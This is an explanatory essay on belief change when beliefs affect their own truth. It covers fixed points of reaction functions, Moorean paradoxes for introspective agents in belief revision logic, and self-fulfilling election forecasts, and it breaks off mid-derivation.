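# Belief change when an agent's own beliefs affect what they are about

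## Beliefs that affect what they are about

Theories of belief change describe how an agent, such as a person, should change its beliefs when it receives new information. Most of them assume that the agent's beliefs do not affect the facts they are about. That is accurate for most subjects, such as eclipses, but some beliefs affect whether they are true. For example, a woman about to jump across a stream is more likely to reach the far bank if she is confident that she will, because confidence steadies her run-up.

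The classic version of the example comes from *The Sentiment of Rationality*, by the American philosopher William James. A climber in the Alps can escape from where he is only by making a terrible leap. He has never tried one like it, so he has no evidence that he can manage it. If hope and confidence make him sure he will land safely, that confidence helps him make the jump, and he does. If fear or a reluctance to believe things without evidence wins out, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. Either way his belief comes true. James contrasted this with the movements of the stars and the events of the past, which don't depend on anyone's wishes, and concluded that the climber does best to believe what he wants to be true.

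Normally a person looks at the evidence before making up her mind. But when the climber asks how likely he is to land, he has to consider how confident he will be at the edge, since confidence helps him land. How confident he will be depends on his answer, so his evidence depends on the conclusion he draws from it. In this report, *self-influence* means the effect of an agent's beliefs on the facts those beliefs are about.

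Philosophers disagree about whether the ordinary standards of rational belief apply to such cases. *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* (2021) argues that they do not apply when believing something guarantees its truth, because rational belief tracks truths that hold independently of the believer's mind, and in these cases there is no such truth to track. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* (2023) defends the opposite view, that some of these beliefs are rational to form and keep even without strong evidence for them. The exemption proposed in the 2021 paper would cover few cases, because beliefs rarely guarantee their own truth. The confidence of the woman at the stream only shifts her odds, which also depend on the width of the water and the strength of her legs. She can be plainly overconfident, or too timid, and it is hard to say what her mistake would be if no standard of evidence applied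 to her.

### Credence, chance and learning

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident of reaching the bank has a credence of 0.8 that she will reach it.

*Chance* is a feature of the world, so a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads whatever anyone thinks about it. Chances also change over time. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Their chance of reaching the center by noon may be 42 percent at the start, 26 percent at 11:30 after some unlucky turns, and 78 percent at 11:45. For the jumper, the chance that matters is the one at take-off, when her confidence has already affected it.

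Under Lewis's *Principal Principle*, someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. A person who remains sure that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads even if the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, because those tosses bear on the next one only through what they suggest about its chance. If she is unsure of the chance, she should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In Lewis's example, she gives credence 0.27 to a chance of 0.5, credence 0.22 to a chance of 0.35 and credence 0.51 to a chance of 0.8, so her credence in heads should be 0.62. The principle does not cover someone with more direct evidence of the outcome, such as a report from a witness who saw the coin land.

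Under *conditionalization*, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, an agent's new credence in a claim should equal its old credence in that claim given the evidence received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this as a procedure in which the agent sets its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, a man has credence 0.5 that his keys are in his coat, 0.3 that they are in the car and 0.2 that they are at the office. If he finds the coat empty, his credence should rise to 0.6 for the car and 0.4 for the office, which keeps the old ratio of three to two.

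Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection principle* is about trusting one's later self. Supposing that her credence in some claim will be 0.7 tomorrow, a person's credence in it today should also be 0.7. Briggs gives a rough version in *Distorted Reflection*, on which today's credence should equal the credence one expects to have later. Someone who thinks her credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 should therefore have a credence of 0.7 now. One well-known apparent exception involves forgetting. A woman eating spaghetti may be nearly certain that she will have forgotten what she ate in a year, but this gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti.

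*Perfect introspection* is certainty, at each moment, about what one's own credences are. If a perfectly introspective person has a credence of 0.4 in success, she has a credence of 1 that her credence in success is 0.4. Nobody is like this (few people could tell whether their credence was 0.40 or 0.43), but the idealization makes the problem clearer, because the agent cannot overlook a mismatch between her credence and the facts it produces.

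### The reaction function

In *Rational Feedback*, the philosopher Grant Reaber studies self-influence by imagining a mind reader who measures a person's credence in an event and then sets the event's chance based on that credence. The *reaction function* f maps each credence c to the chance f(c) that the event would have if the person held c. A *fixed point* is a credence c for which f(c) = c, so if the person holds it, the event's chance equals her credence.

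Suppose that for the woman at the stream

f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c.

Her chance of getting across is f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is her credence that she will get across. Her chance is therefore 0.2 if she has no confidence and 0.7 if she has complete confidence. She is overconfident if her credence is 0.9, since her chance is then 0.65, and too timid if it is 0.1, since her chance is then 0.25. Her credence equals her chance only at the fixed point, c = 0.4. Reaber uses the Principal Principle to show that, if she knows f and introspects perfectly, 0.4 is also the only credence she can rationally have at take-off. If her credence were 0.9, she would know that people with that credence have a 0.65 chance of getting across, and her credence would not match the chance she knew she had.

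The example also shows a limit of James's advice. Complete confidence brought his climber success, so it was both useful and accurate. For the woman at the stream, complete confidence would be inaccurate, because it gives her only a 0.7 chance of success, but it would still serve her better than the accurate credence, which gives her a 0.4 chance. Anyone developing a theory of belief change therefore has to decide whether it is about useful or accurate beliefs.

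Other reaction functions have several fixed points. In one possible version of the Alpine leap, a climber is bound to fall if his credence that he will land is below 0.25, and bound to land if it is above 0.75. Between those values, his chance of landing is f(c) = 2c − 0.5, where c is his credence. A climber who is certain he will fall is right, and so is one who is certain he will land. These are the two outcomes James described. The third fixed point is 0.5, where the climber's chance of landing also equals his credence. The function alone gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

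Some cases have no fixed point. Suppose the stream is too wide for the woman, but a friend on the far bank watches her face and reaches out to catch her only if she looks doubtful. Her chance of getting across is 0.9 if her credence that she will make it is 0.5 or less, and 0.1 if her credence is higher. Any credence she adopts is therefore wrong, because it differs from the resulting chance. This *self-refuting case* depends on the friend's all-or-nothing reaction. If her chance fell smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1 as her confidence grew, it would match her credence at some point.

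Self-influence also causes problems for Reflection, even when the agent forgets nothing. If the woman with the single fixed point supposes that her credence will be 0.9 when she takes off, she should now think her chance is 0.65, but Reflection requires 0.9. She can satisfy Reflection only if she is already certain that her credence will be at a fixed point when she takes off.

### Cause, evidence and part

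In the examples so far, the belief helps to cause the fact. It can do this through another person's response as well as through the believer's own body. In one of Reaber's cases, a man plans to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date, and she can tell from his manner whether he expects her to say yes. If she likes confidence, his expectation helps bring about a yes.

A belief can also be evidence of a fact that it does not help cause. Reaber imagines a perfectly reliable predictor who has foreseen a person's credence and set the chance of some event according to it, using a function the person knows. The event may even be in the past by the time she forms her credence. Her credence has no causal influence on the event, but it is evidence of what the predictor did. Reaber calls this "Newcombian" feedback, after Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty depending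 on a forecast of the player's choice. It seems to him that a rational credence must be a fixed point here too, but he does not argue for this.

Finally, a belief can be part of the fact it is about. For example, suppose the claim is that Ann is certain of nothing at this moment. If Ann becomes certain of this claim, it is false without any intervening process, because her certainty is itself a counterexample. In such cases the reaction function often yields only 0 or 1, since Ann's state of mind settles whether the claim is true.

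We can tell the three apart by imagining that something outside the agent, such as a pill, changes the belief. A pill that made the jumper confident would improve her jump. A pill given after the predictor had acted would not affect the event. A pill that made Ann certain that she is certain of nothing would make that belief false by logic alone.

Beliefs can also affect things other than what they are about. Reaber describes a mind reader who vows to kill a person if her credence in some claim comes near 0 or 1, and who then offers to tell her whether the claim is true. Her credence affects whether she survives, but not whether the claim is true. The case is still a problem for Bayesians, who can ordinarily prove that looking at free evidence never lowers one's expected prospects, because here she should refuse the offer.

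### Where to be and how to get there

A *static* account of belief specifies which credences are acceptable at a single time, and a *dynamic* account specifies how to get from one set of credences to the next. Philosophers often call these "synchronic" and "diachronic" accounts. The Principal Principle is static and conditionalization is dynamic. Reflection is also static, even though it mentions a later time, because it constrains only what a person thinks now.

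The two kinds of account can conflict even without self-influence. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) describes someone who spends a week building a duplicate of her own brain in a vat. On Friday she switches it on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. If beliefs should fit present evidence, and she and the duplicate have the same evidence, she should now be undecided about which of the two she is. Schwarz disagrees. On Monday she already knew everything that would happen, and none of it counted against her being an ordinary person, so he thinks she has no reason to change her mind. He adds a betting argument about a variant in which she copies her whole body. On Monday she would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school, and on Saturday, now undecided, she would sell it back for $0.60, losing $0.30. Schwarz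 mentions that his principle might need an exception for "self-verifying" beliefs, but sets them aside because his cases do not involve them.

Self-influence widens the gap between the two accounts. The acceptable credence for the woman at the stream is 0.4, but that is a static result. Suppose her credence is 0.9. She might work out that her chance is 0.65 and adopt that figure. Her chance would then be 0.525, and if she adopted that, it would become 0.4625. Each correction changes the chance she is trying to match, but in this example it also halves her distance from 0.4, so she can get as close as she likes. Or she might solve the equation and go to 0.4 directly. Conditionalization does not obviously describe either route, since she has learned nothing new about the stream or her legs.

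An account of belief change under self-influence therefore has five questions to answer about any given case:

- Existence: is there a credence, or a set of beliefs, that the agent can rest in?
- Selection: if there are several, which should the agent adopt?
- Path: by what steps does the agent get there from where it starts?
- Stability after adoption: does the belief survive being held, or does holding it set off further changes?
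- Correction by experience: if the agent has settled on the wrong belief, can the course of events put it right?

A fixed point is by definition still right once an agent holds it, but stability matters because the agent's credence can drift. The woman's fixed point at 0.4 is *attracting*. If her credence drifts to 0.5, her chance becomes 0.45, and matching that chance moves her credence back toward 0.4. The climber's fixed point at 0.5 is *repelling*, so he could stay there only if his credence never drifted. If it drifts to 0.52, his chance becomes 0.54, and as he keeps adjusting, his credence passes through 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82 to certainty.

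Experience can make an agent's credence accurate without showing her that a different credence would have led to a better result. Suppose the woman jumps the stream every day without knowing f, and sets her credence by her recent record. If she starts at 0.9, she will get across about 65 percent of the time, lower her credence, do somewhat worse, and in the long run settle near 0.4, where her credence matches her record. She will then believe that she crosses this stream four times in ten, without having learned that with complete confidence she would cross it seven times in ten. The climber's position is worse. If he had many such leaps to make and began by expecting to fall, he would fall every time, and no number of falls would give him a reason to think that expecting to land would have worked.

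## Learning that it is raining when you have beliefs about your beliefs

Ann could not become certain that she was certain of nothing without making that belief false. A milder version of this problem can affect anyone who has opinions about their own beliefs. When they learn a new fact, their beliefs change, so some of their old opinions about what they believe may now be wrong.

Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *Belief Change for Introspective Agents* (1999), showed that having beliefs about one's own beliefs causes trouble in one of the simplest cases of learning. A man has no opinion on whether it is raining in Uppsala, and he knows that he has none. He then learns that it is raining. If he follows the standard rules for revising beliefs, he ends up believing both that it is raining and that he does not believe it is.

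### The AGM rules

The standard rules come from AGM, a theory named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with full beliefs instead of credences, so an agent believes a sentence, believes its negation or has no opinion. His *belief set* contains everything he believes and everything that follows logically from it. No real person draws all those consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* reports Isaac Levi's suggestion that the set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not he has thought of it.

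*Belief revision* is the change of a belief set to take in new information while staying consistent. If the agent believes the opposite of what he has learned, he first gives up that belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. He then adds the new sentence and its consequences. Only three of the AGM postulates matter for the Uppsala case:

- Success: after revising by a sentence, the agent believes it.
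- Preservation: if the new sentence is compatible with what the agent already believes, he keeps all his old beliefs.
- Consistency: if the new sentence does not contradict itself, the agent's new beliefs are consistent.

Preservation reflects the idea that people shouldn't give up beliefs without a reason. If a man thinks the bakery closes at six and has no opinion about the weather, news of rain gives him no reason to change his mind about the bakery.

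### Where the rules go wrong

Let r stand for "it is raining in Uppsala". The trouble takes four steps to derive:

1. Before the news, the man believes neither r nor its negation. He also believes, correctly, that he does not believe r.
2. He learns r. By Success, he now believes r.
3. Since r was compatible with his earlier beliefs, Preservation requires him to keep them all, including the belief that he does not believe r.
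4. He therefore believes r, and believes that he does not believe r.

The result doesn't depend on anything particular to the man or the weather. Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, get the same result from a person who tosses a coin, is aware of having no opinion on how it landed, and then looks.

At least one of the man's new beliefs is false, because he does now believe that it is raining. But the two beliefs do not contradict each other, since it can rain without his believing it. We can derive a contradiction using the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to assert "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", although the sentence could easily be true. Caie's *Doxastic Logic* sets out Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 explanation. A man who believes the whole sentence believes that it is raining and, if he is aware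 of his own beliefs, believes that he believes it. But he also believes that he does not, so his beliefs are inconsistent. A consistent person who is aware of his beliefs therefore cannot believe a sentence of this kind, even when it is true. So the man in Uppsala becomes inconsistent just by learning that it is raining, which violates the Consistency postulate.

Lindström and Rabinowicz trace the puzzle to the "paradox of serious possibility" in Fuhrmann's *Reflective modalities and theory change* (1989). A claim is a serious possibility for someone if nothing he believes rules it out. Before the news, dry weather is a serious possibility for the man. If his belief set includes the judgment that dry weather is a serious possibility, Preservation makes him keep this judgment after he learns that it is raining. Lindström and Rabinowicz point out in *DDL Unlimited* that Fuhrmann's proof used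 the general principle that people who do not believe something always believe that they do not believe it, rather than the assumption that the man believes he has no opinion.

Fuhrmann discusses Levi's solution, which was to keep judgments of serious possibility out of the belief set. Levi thought that these judgments express a person's assessment of his options and are neither true nor false. This may be right about "it might be dry", but it is harder to accept for the Uppsala case, because "I do not believe that it is raining" is an ordinary report about a person that was true before the news and false afterwards.

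### Being told what you do not believe

Preservation looks like the rule to give up, because the man's belief that he does not believe r was compatible with r but not with his coming to believe r. Lindström and Rabinowicz had already concluded in *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (1997) that an account of agents with beliefs about their beliefs must drop Preservation. One replacement they considered was "cautious" expansion, in which the man gives up the belief that he does not believe r before he adds r.

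This works for news about the weather only if his beliefs about his own beliefs are never mistaken. Otherwise he might give up the belief that he does not believe r but still believe that he holds it, and so be wrong about one of his beliefs about his beliefs.

A different piece of news causes a problem even without Preservation. Suppose it is raining, the man has no opinion about it, and someone tells him, "It is raining and you do not believe that it is." This is true, so he should be able to learn it. By Success, he must then believe the whole sentence, but it is Moore's sentence, which no consistent, self-aware person can believe.

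Lindström and Rabinowicz draw a striking general result from the story. Suppose an agent

- satisfies Success,
- can revise by any claim,
- never becomes inconsistent by learning a truth, and
- never believes a Moore sentence while consistent.

If such an agent is consistent, it must already believe every truth and no falsehood. If it did not believe some truth p, someone could tell it "p, and you do not believe p", and it would have no acceptable state to move to. Together, the conditions therefore rule out any consistent agent that has something to learn, although each one looks reasonable for an ordinary learner.

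### Beliefs held in one state about another

Lindström and Rabinowicz looked for a solution within *dynamic doxastic logic*, a formal language for belief change that the Swedish logician Krister Segerberg developed. In this language, Bα means that the agent believes α, and [∗α]β means that β would be true if the agent revised his beliefs by α. In the basic version, agents have beliefs only about the external world. In the full version, they can also have beliefs about their own beliefs and learn about them, so both Uppsala stories arise there.

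Their solution starts by distinguishing the man's state before he heard the news from his state afterward. Once he has heard it, he can have beliefs about either state. He can believe that he had no opinion a minute ago, and he can have a separate view about whether he has one now.

The *two-dimensional semantics* builds this into the conditions for a sentence to be true. A *state* covers both the external world and the agent's beliefs. Instead of being true or false at a single state, a sentence is true or false at a pair of states x and y. Here x is the state in which the agent holds his beliefs and y is the state they are about. The important clauses are these:

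- Bα is true at (x, y) if α is true at (z, y) for every state z compatible with what the agent believes, in x, about y.
- [∗α]β is true at (x, y) if β is true at (z, y) for every state z that the agent might reach from x by revising his beliefs about y with α.
- †α is true at (x, y) if α is true at (x, x).

When the agent learns something, x changes but y stays fixed, so the rules of revision apply to what he believes about the state he was in before learning it. The dagger operator, †, shifts the point of reference to his new state.

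For the man in Uppsala, Success and Preservation still yield

[∗r](Br ∧ B¬Br).

This now means that after hearing the news he believes that, in his earlier state, it was raining and he did not believe it. Both beliefs are true. A paradox would need the formula

[∗r]†(Br ∧ B¬Br),

on which he has those beliefs about his present state. That formula does not follow. The story in which someone tells him "it is raining and you do not believe it" works the same way. He comes to believe that this was true when he heard it, and it was.

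Enqvist and Olsson found the same idea in other logics. Giacomo Bonanno's logic gives each belief a time, so the man believes at time 1 that it is raining and that he did not believe this at time 0, which is not puzzling. Enqvist and Olsson showed how to translate the two-dimensional logic into Bonanno's, and a system of Johan van Benthem's into the two-dimensional logic, so that every valid inference remains valid. They concluded that the three solutions are essentially one. Their proofs don't fully establish this, because they did not show that an inference is valid in the original logic whenever its translation is. Still, logicians reached the solution from quite different starting points, which counts in its favor.

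Segerberg himself took a different approach in *Moore problems in full dynamic doxastic logic* (2006), redefining revision so that learning r always means taking in "r, and I believe r". This conflicts with the man's belief that he does not believe r, so Preservation no longer applies and he can drop that belief. The same problem can arise for someone who is mistaken about what he believes about his beliefs, and Segerberg excluded such people by assuming stronger powers of introspection. Enqvist and Olsson object that he gives no independent reason for the new definition. People often accept that it is raining without forming a view about their own minds, and they may be quite rational to do so.

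### What the man believes now

The two-dimensional semantics has a serious limitation, which Lindström and Rabinowicz acknowledge. It determines only what the agent, after learning something, believes about the state he was in before he learned it. Taken strictly, it does not even determine whether the man in Uppsala, after learning that it is raining, believes that it is raining now.

The theory needs *transfer principles*, rules for carrying new beliefs about the old state over to the new one. The rule is easy to state for beliefs about the external world, because changing his mind does not affect it. The man should believe a claim about the world as it is now if and only if he believes it about the world as it was just before. This doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, but one can add it as an extra condition.

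Beliefs about beliefs are harder to update. When the agent learns that it is raining in Sweden, he should keep his belief that he believes the earth is round, if he had it, but give up his belief that he has no opinion about the rain. Lindström and Rabinowicz had no general rule for deciding which beliefs about his own beliefs he should keep, and left the problem for later work.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between revision and *update*, drawn in the early 1990s, helps to show what such a rule has to do. People revise when they learn more about a world that has stayed the same, and they update when they learn that the world has changed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns instead that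 someone has since put a book on the table, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

She starts with two possibilities, "only a book" and "only a magazine". To revise, she crosses out any that conflict with the news. To update, she keeps both and works out how each would have changed. "Only a book" stays the same, while "only a magazine" becomes "a book and a magazine".

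The man in Uppsala has to both revise and update his beliefs. He begins with two possibilities. In one it is raining, in the other it is dry, and in both he has no opinion about which. When he learns that it is raining, he should cross out the dry possibility, which is revision because the weather has stayed the same. In the possibility that remains, he should then change "he has no opinion" to "he believes that it is raining", which is an update because his mind has changed. The paradox came from assuming that his mind, like the weather, had stayed the same.

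### An agent that remembers being wrong

In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues developed an account in which an agent makes both kinds of change at once. The situation calculus is a logical language that computer scientists use to describe actions and their effects. A situation includes the history of actions that led to it. The agent ranks the situations it considers possible by plausibility, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones.

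When the agent acts, it replaces each situation it considers possible with the one that would result from the action. If the action is an observation, the agent also discards every situation in which the observation would have come out differently. So it revises its beliefs about the world while keeping its beliefs about itself up to date. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the agent always knows what it does and does not believe.

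Their main example has two rooms, each with a light that is on. The agent is in room 2, but it believes that it is in room 1 and that the light there is off. It checks the light and finds that it is on, so it concludes that the light in room 1 is on. It then checks which room it is in and finds that it is not in room 1. Now it believes that it was not in room 1 a moment ago but thought that it was. This is a Moore sentence in the past tense, which the agent can consistently believe. The agent also realizes that it has seen only the light in room 2, so it no longer has an opinion about the light in room 1. Finally, it walks into room 1 and sees that the light is on.

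The agent can also distinguish two reasons for changing its mind. If it used to believe the light was off and now believes it is on, it knows whether it was mistaken before or the light has changed since.

Experience can therefore correct this agent's beliefs, but only within limits. Its sensors never err, and it never reconsiders a situation it has discarded. If the true situation is not among those it considers possible, an observation may eliminate all of them. The agent would then believe everything, including contradictions, and could not recover.

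Shapiro and colleagues also tried letting the plausibility ranking change after an observation, but this interfered with the agent's beliefs about itself. In one version, the agent lost track of what it believed. In another, it believed that the light was off but expected that, after looking, it would believe the light was on. They kept the ranking fixed to avoid both problems.

### Calculating the new beliefs

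*Dynamic epistemic logic* studies how knowledge and belief change when agents receive information, and it provides a more general version of the missing rule. Here, learning something changes the whole model of what the agent considers possible, including what the agent believes in each possibility. *Reduction laws* then translate any claim about what the agent will believe afterwards into a claim about what it believes now. In van Benthem's system, as long as α is possible, the law for belief amounts to this:

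After learning α, the agent believes β exactly if it now believes, supposing α, that β will be true once it has learned α.

This gives the result Lindström and Rabinowicz wanted from their transfer principles. Let α be "it is raining". The weather does not depend on what the man learns, so he will believe that it is raining. "I do not believe that it is raining" will be false once he has heard the news, so he should not carry it over. He can keep his belief that he believes the earth is round, provided he thinks that rain has no bearing on the earth's shape.

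The man therefore has only one stable state, in which he believes that it is raining and believes that he believes it. He can work out this state before he hears the news and reach it in a single step, and being in it does not make any of his beliefs false.

This assumes that he knows how he will respond to the news. Caie notes that, in the usual models, an agent who learns a plain fact also believes that it believes the fact, believes that it believes that, and so on. Someone who wrongly expected to ignore the weather report would mispredict his own beliefs, so the law would not describe him. The jumper's case likewise assumes that she knows her reaction function.

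The reduction laws also show what happens when someone tells the man "it is raining and you do not believe it". Learning this removes every possibility in which it is dry, so he comes to believe that it is raining. The sentence is then false in every possibility that remains. Logicians call this an *unsuccessful update*, because the agent learns something true and ends up not believing it. Caie reports that Holliday and Icard showed in 2010 that, for introspective agents, all sentences that become false in this way are in a certain sense Moorean. Sentences that do not mention belief, such as "it is raining", stay true when the agent learns them.

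Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014), in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, conclude that Lindström and Rabinowicz were wrong to blame Preservation in their first attempt at a solution. They would instead give up Success for sentences about the agent's own beliefs. In their view, people should not always come to believe what they learn, because learning it may have made it false. They accept the reasoning behind the two-dimensional semantics but think the semantics only appears to keep Success, because it changes what the revision operator means. They would keep that operator as a description of a move from one state to the next, and they build three versions of Segerberg's logic with their own reduction laws.

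The two sides agree that the man comes to believe that what he heard was true when he heard it, and that he does not believe it is true now. Whether Success holds depends on whether believing what he learned means believing that it was true then or that it is true now. Caie describes a reply that would save Success by treating the objects of belief as claims about particular times. If the man learns that it was raining at noon and that he did not believe it at noon, this is still true at one o'clock, and he can believe it then without conflict.

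### Truths that nobody can believe in time

So far the news has been about the state the man was in when he received it. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this *backward-looking* revision, and they think it is typical of what people learn through perception or introspection. In *forward-looking* revision, an agent has to come to believe a given claim about the state it will be in after the revision. Their example is a computer that has to reorganize its beliefs to accommodate a new one.

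Since the old state no longer matters, a single point of reference is enough, and the original difficulties return. The agent cannot always keep its old beliefs, because moving to a new state may falsify some of them. It still seems reasonable to require success, since the task is to end up with the belief, but this makes some tasks impossible. "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" may be true of the man before he starts, but if he believed it, he would believe that it was raining, and the sentence would be false. Lindström and Rabinowicz call such a claim a *doxastic blindspot*, because it can be true but nobody can consistently believe it about himself.

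The man can tolerate a blindspot, because he can leave the sentence unbelieved while it is true and later believe that it used to be true. An agent with credences can't do this, because it must have some credence in the claim, and a sentence about its own credence can make every possible credence wrong. Anyone whose beliefs help to cause what they are about must also consider what will be true once they hold those beliefs. The woman at the stream, for example, needs a credence that matches the chance she has as a result of holding it. Lindström and Rabinowicz offered only preliminary suggestions for a logic of this forward-looking revision.

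## A published forecast that changes the vote

A newspaper that forecasts an election needs a number that is still right once voters have read it, just as the woman at the stream needs a credence that is still right once she holds it. Some voters like to back the likely winner (the *bandwagon effect*), and others side with whoever is behind (the *underdog effect*). Gill (2020), in *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win*, reports on a study of thousands of French elections, which suggests that some voters want to vote for the eventual winner and that they often sway the result.

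The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reactions like these make it impossible to forecast the economy by economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, summarizes his reasoning. Any forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome. The forecaster can allow for the reaction and publish a corrected figure, but people will then react to that figure, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the same difficulty affected forecasts about society in general.

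The sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and in 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper wrote of an "Oedipus effect", named after the king who met his fate because of a prophecy. These effects also make theories about society harder to test. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a false prediction may come true because people believed it, and a correct one may fail for the same reason.

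### Why a correct forecast can exist

Two replies to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished *private* predictions, which nobody else hears and which therefore change nothing, from *public* ones. They concluded that a public prediction can come true despite its effects whenever the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections, reached the same conclusion in the other reply.

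In an election with two candidates, let x be the vote share that the newspaper forecasts for one of them, and f(x) the share she then receives. Her vote share is also the chance that a randomly chosen voter picked her, so f is a reaction function like the jumper's. The public forecast is correct if x is a fixed point of f, where f(x) = x.

Suppose f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The proof that a fixed point exists is short:

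1. Let g(x) = f(x) − x, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast.
2. At x = 0, g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0 because no vote share is negative.
3. At x = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no vote share is above 1.
4. Since f is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 0 must equal 0 somewhere along the way.
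5. Where g(x) = 0, f(x) = x.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument with a drawing. Any line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

Suppose 30 percent of a town's voters will vote for Ruiz as mayor whatever happens, 20 percent will vote for her opponent whatever happens, and the other half react to forecasts. (That half is far larger than it would be in a real election, but it makes the effect easy to see.) With no forecast, this half would split evenly, and Ruiz would get 55 percent of the vote.

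If these voters like a winner, the fraction of them who choose Ruiz might equal her announced share, x, so that her actual share is f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. If the newspaper publishes the accurate private forecast of 55 percent, she gets 57.5 percent. If it publishes 60 percent, she gets 60 percent. If the voters prefer the underdog, the fraction who choose her might be 1 − x, so that f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x. Publishing 55 percent then gives her 52.5 percent, and the correct public forecast is about 53.3 percent. In both cases, publishing the private forecast makes it wrong, but a different published forecast would have been right.

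With three or more candidates, a forecast is a list of vote shares that add up to 1, and the proof needs *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*. According to the theorem, every continuous function from a nonempty, compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points, and a set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. The possible forecasts for three candidates form a triangle, which is convex and compact.

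Neither theorem limits the number of fixed points. Suppose 35 percent of voters are loyal to each of two candidates, and the remaining 30 percent vote for whoever the newspaper expects to win. A forecast that Ruiz will get 65 percent of the vote will be correct, and so will a forecast of 35 percent, so the newspaper's choice between them decides the election. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards having more than one correct forecast as the real difficulty, and proposes announcing a set of probabilities instead of one.

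### What the forecaster has to assume

The vote may not change continuously with the forecast. Suppose the 30 percent are contrarians who vote for Ruiz unless the newspaper forecasts more than half the vote for her. She then gets 65 percent after any forecast up to 50 percent, and 35 percent after any higher one. No forecast is correct, so this is a self-refuting case, like the case of the woman whose friend catches her only when she looks doubtful.

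Critics have objected that vote totals are whole numbers and so cannot vary continuously. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that Simon's argument was invalid because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices. He was right about the theorem, but the objection often makes little practical difference. If each voter changes their mind at a different forecast, the result moves by one vote at a time, and some forecast will be correct to within one vote. The error is large only if many voters change their minds at the same forecast, as the contrarians do.

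*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objects more broadly that the substance of Simon's proof is sociological, not mathematical. The theorem does assume a definite function from forecasts to results, and mathematics cannot show that voters' reactions have that form.

Even where the function exists, the forecaster has to know it. Palacio-Vera stresses that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own fixed point. In the bandwagon town, if only half of the voters who react to forecasts saw the newspaper and the other half split evenly, the correct forecast would be about 56.7 percent instead of 60. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 model of farm prices, in which prices reach equilibrium if and only if the public forecast is perfect.

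Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that there may be no statistically correct public prediction, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 replies therefore show that correct public forecasts are possible in principle, but not that real forecasters can usually make them.

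### Correcting the forecast again and again

Morgenstern's endless series of corrections sometimes leads to the right answer. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck suggested that a correct public prediction is possible provided the corrections converge on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting misreading of their theorem. A forecaster who knows f can solve f(x) = x and publish the answer at once, whether or not repeated correction would have reached it.

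The difference matters because a fixed point can exist even when repeated correction never reaches it. The table shows what happens when a forecaster starts with a number c, uses f(c) as the next forecast and repeats. The first function describes the woman at the stream, and the last describes the Alpine climber.

| Reaction function | Slope | Fixed point | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
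| f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.65, 0.525, 0.4625, and on towards 0.4 |
| f(c) = 0.8 − 0.5c | −0.5 | 0.533 | 0.55, 0.525, 0.5375, 0.531, and on towards 0.533 |
| f(c) = 1 − c | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, without end |
| f(c) = 1.25 − 1.5c, kept between 0 and 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.545, 0.4325, and eventually 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| f(c) = 2c − 0.5, kept between 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 (also 0 and 1) | 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82, 1 |

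The slope of f explains the pattern. Let c\* be a fixed point. If f is a straight line with slope s, then

f(c) − c\* = s(c − c\*),

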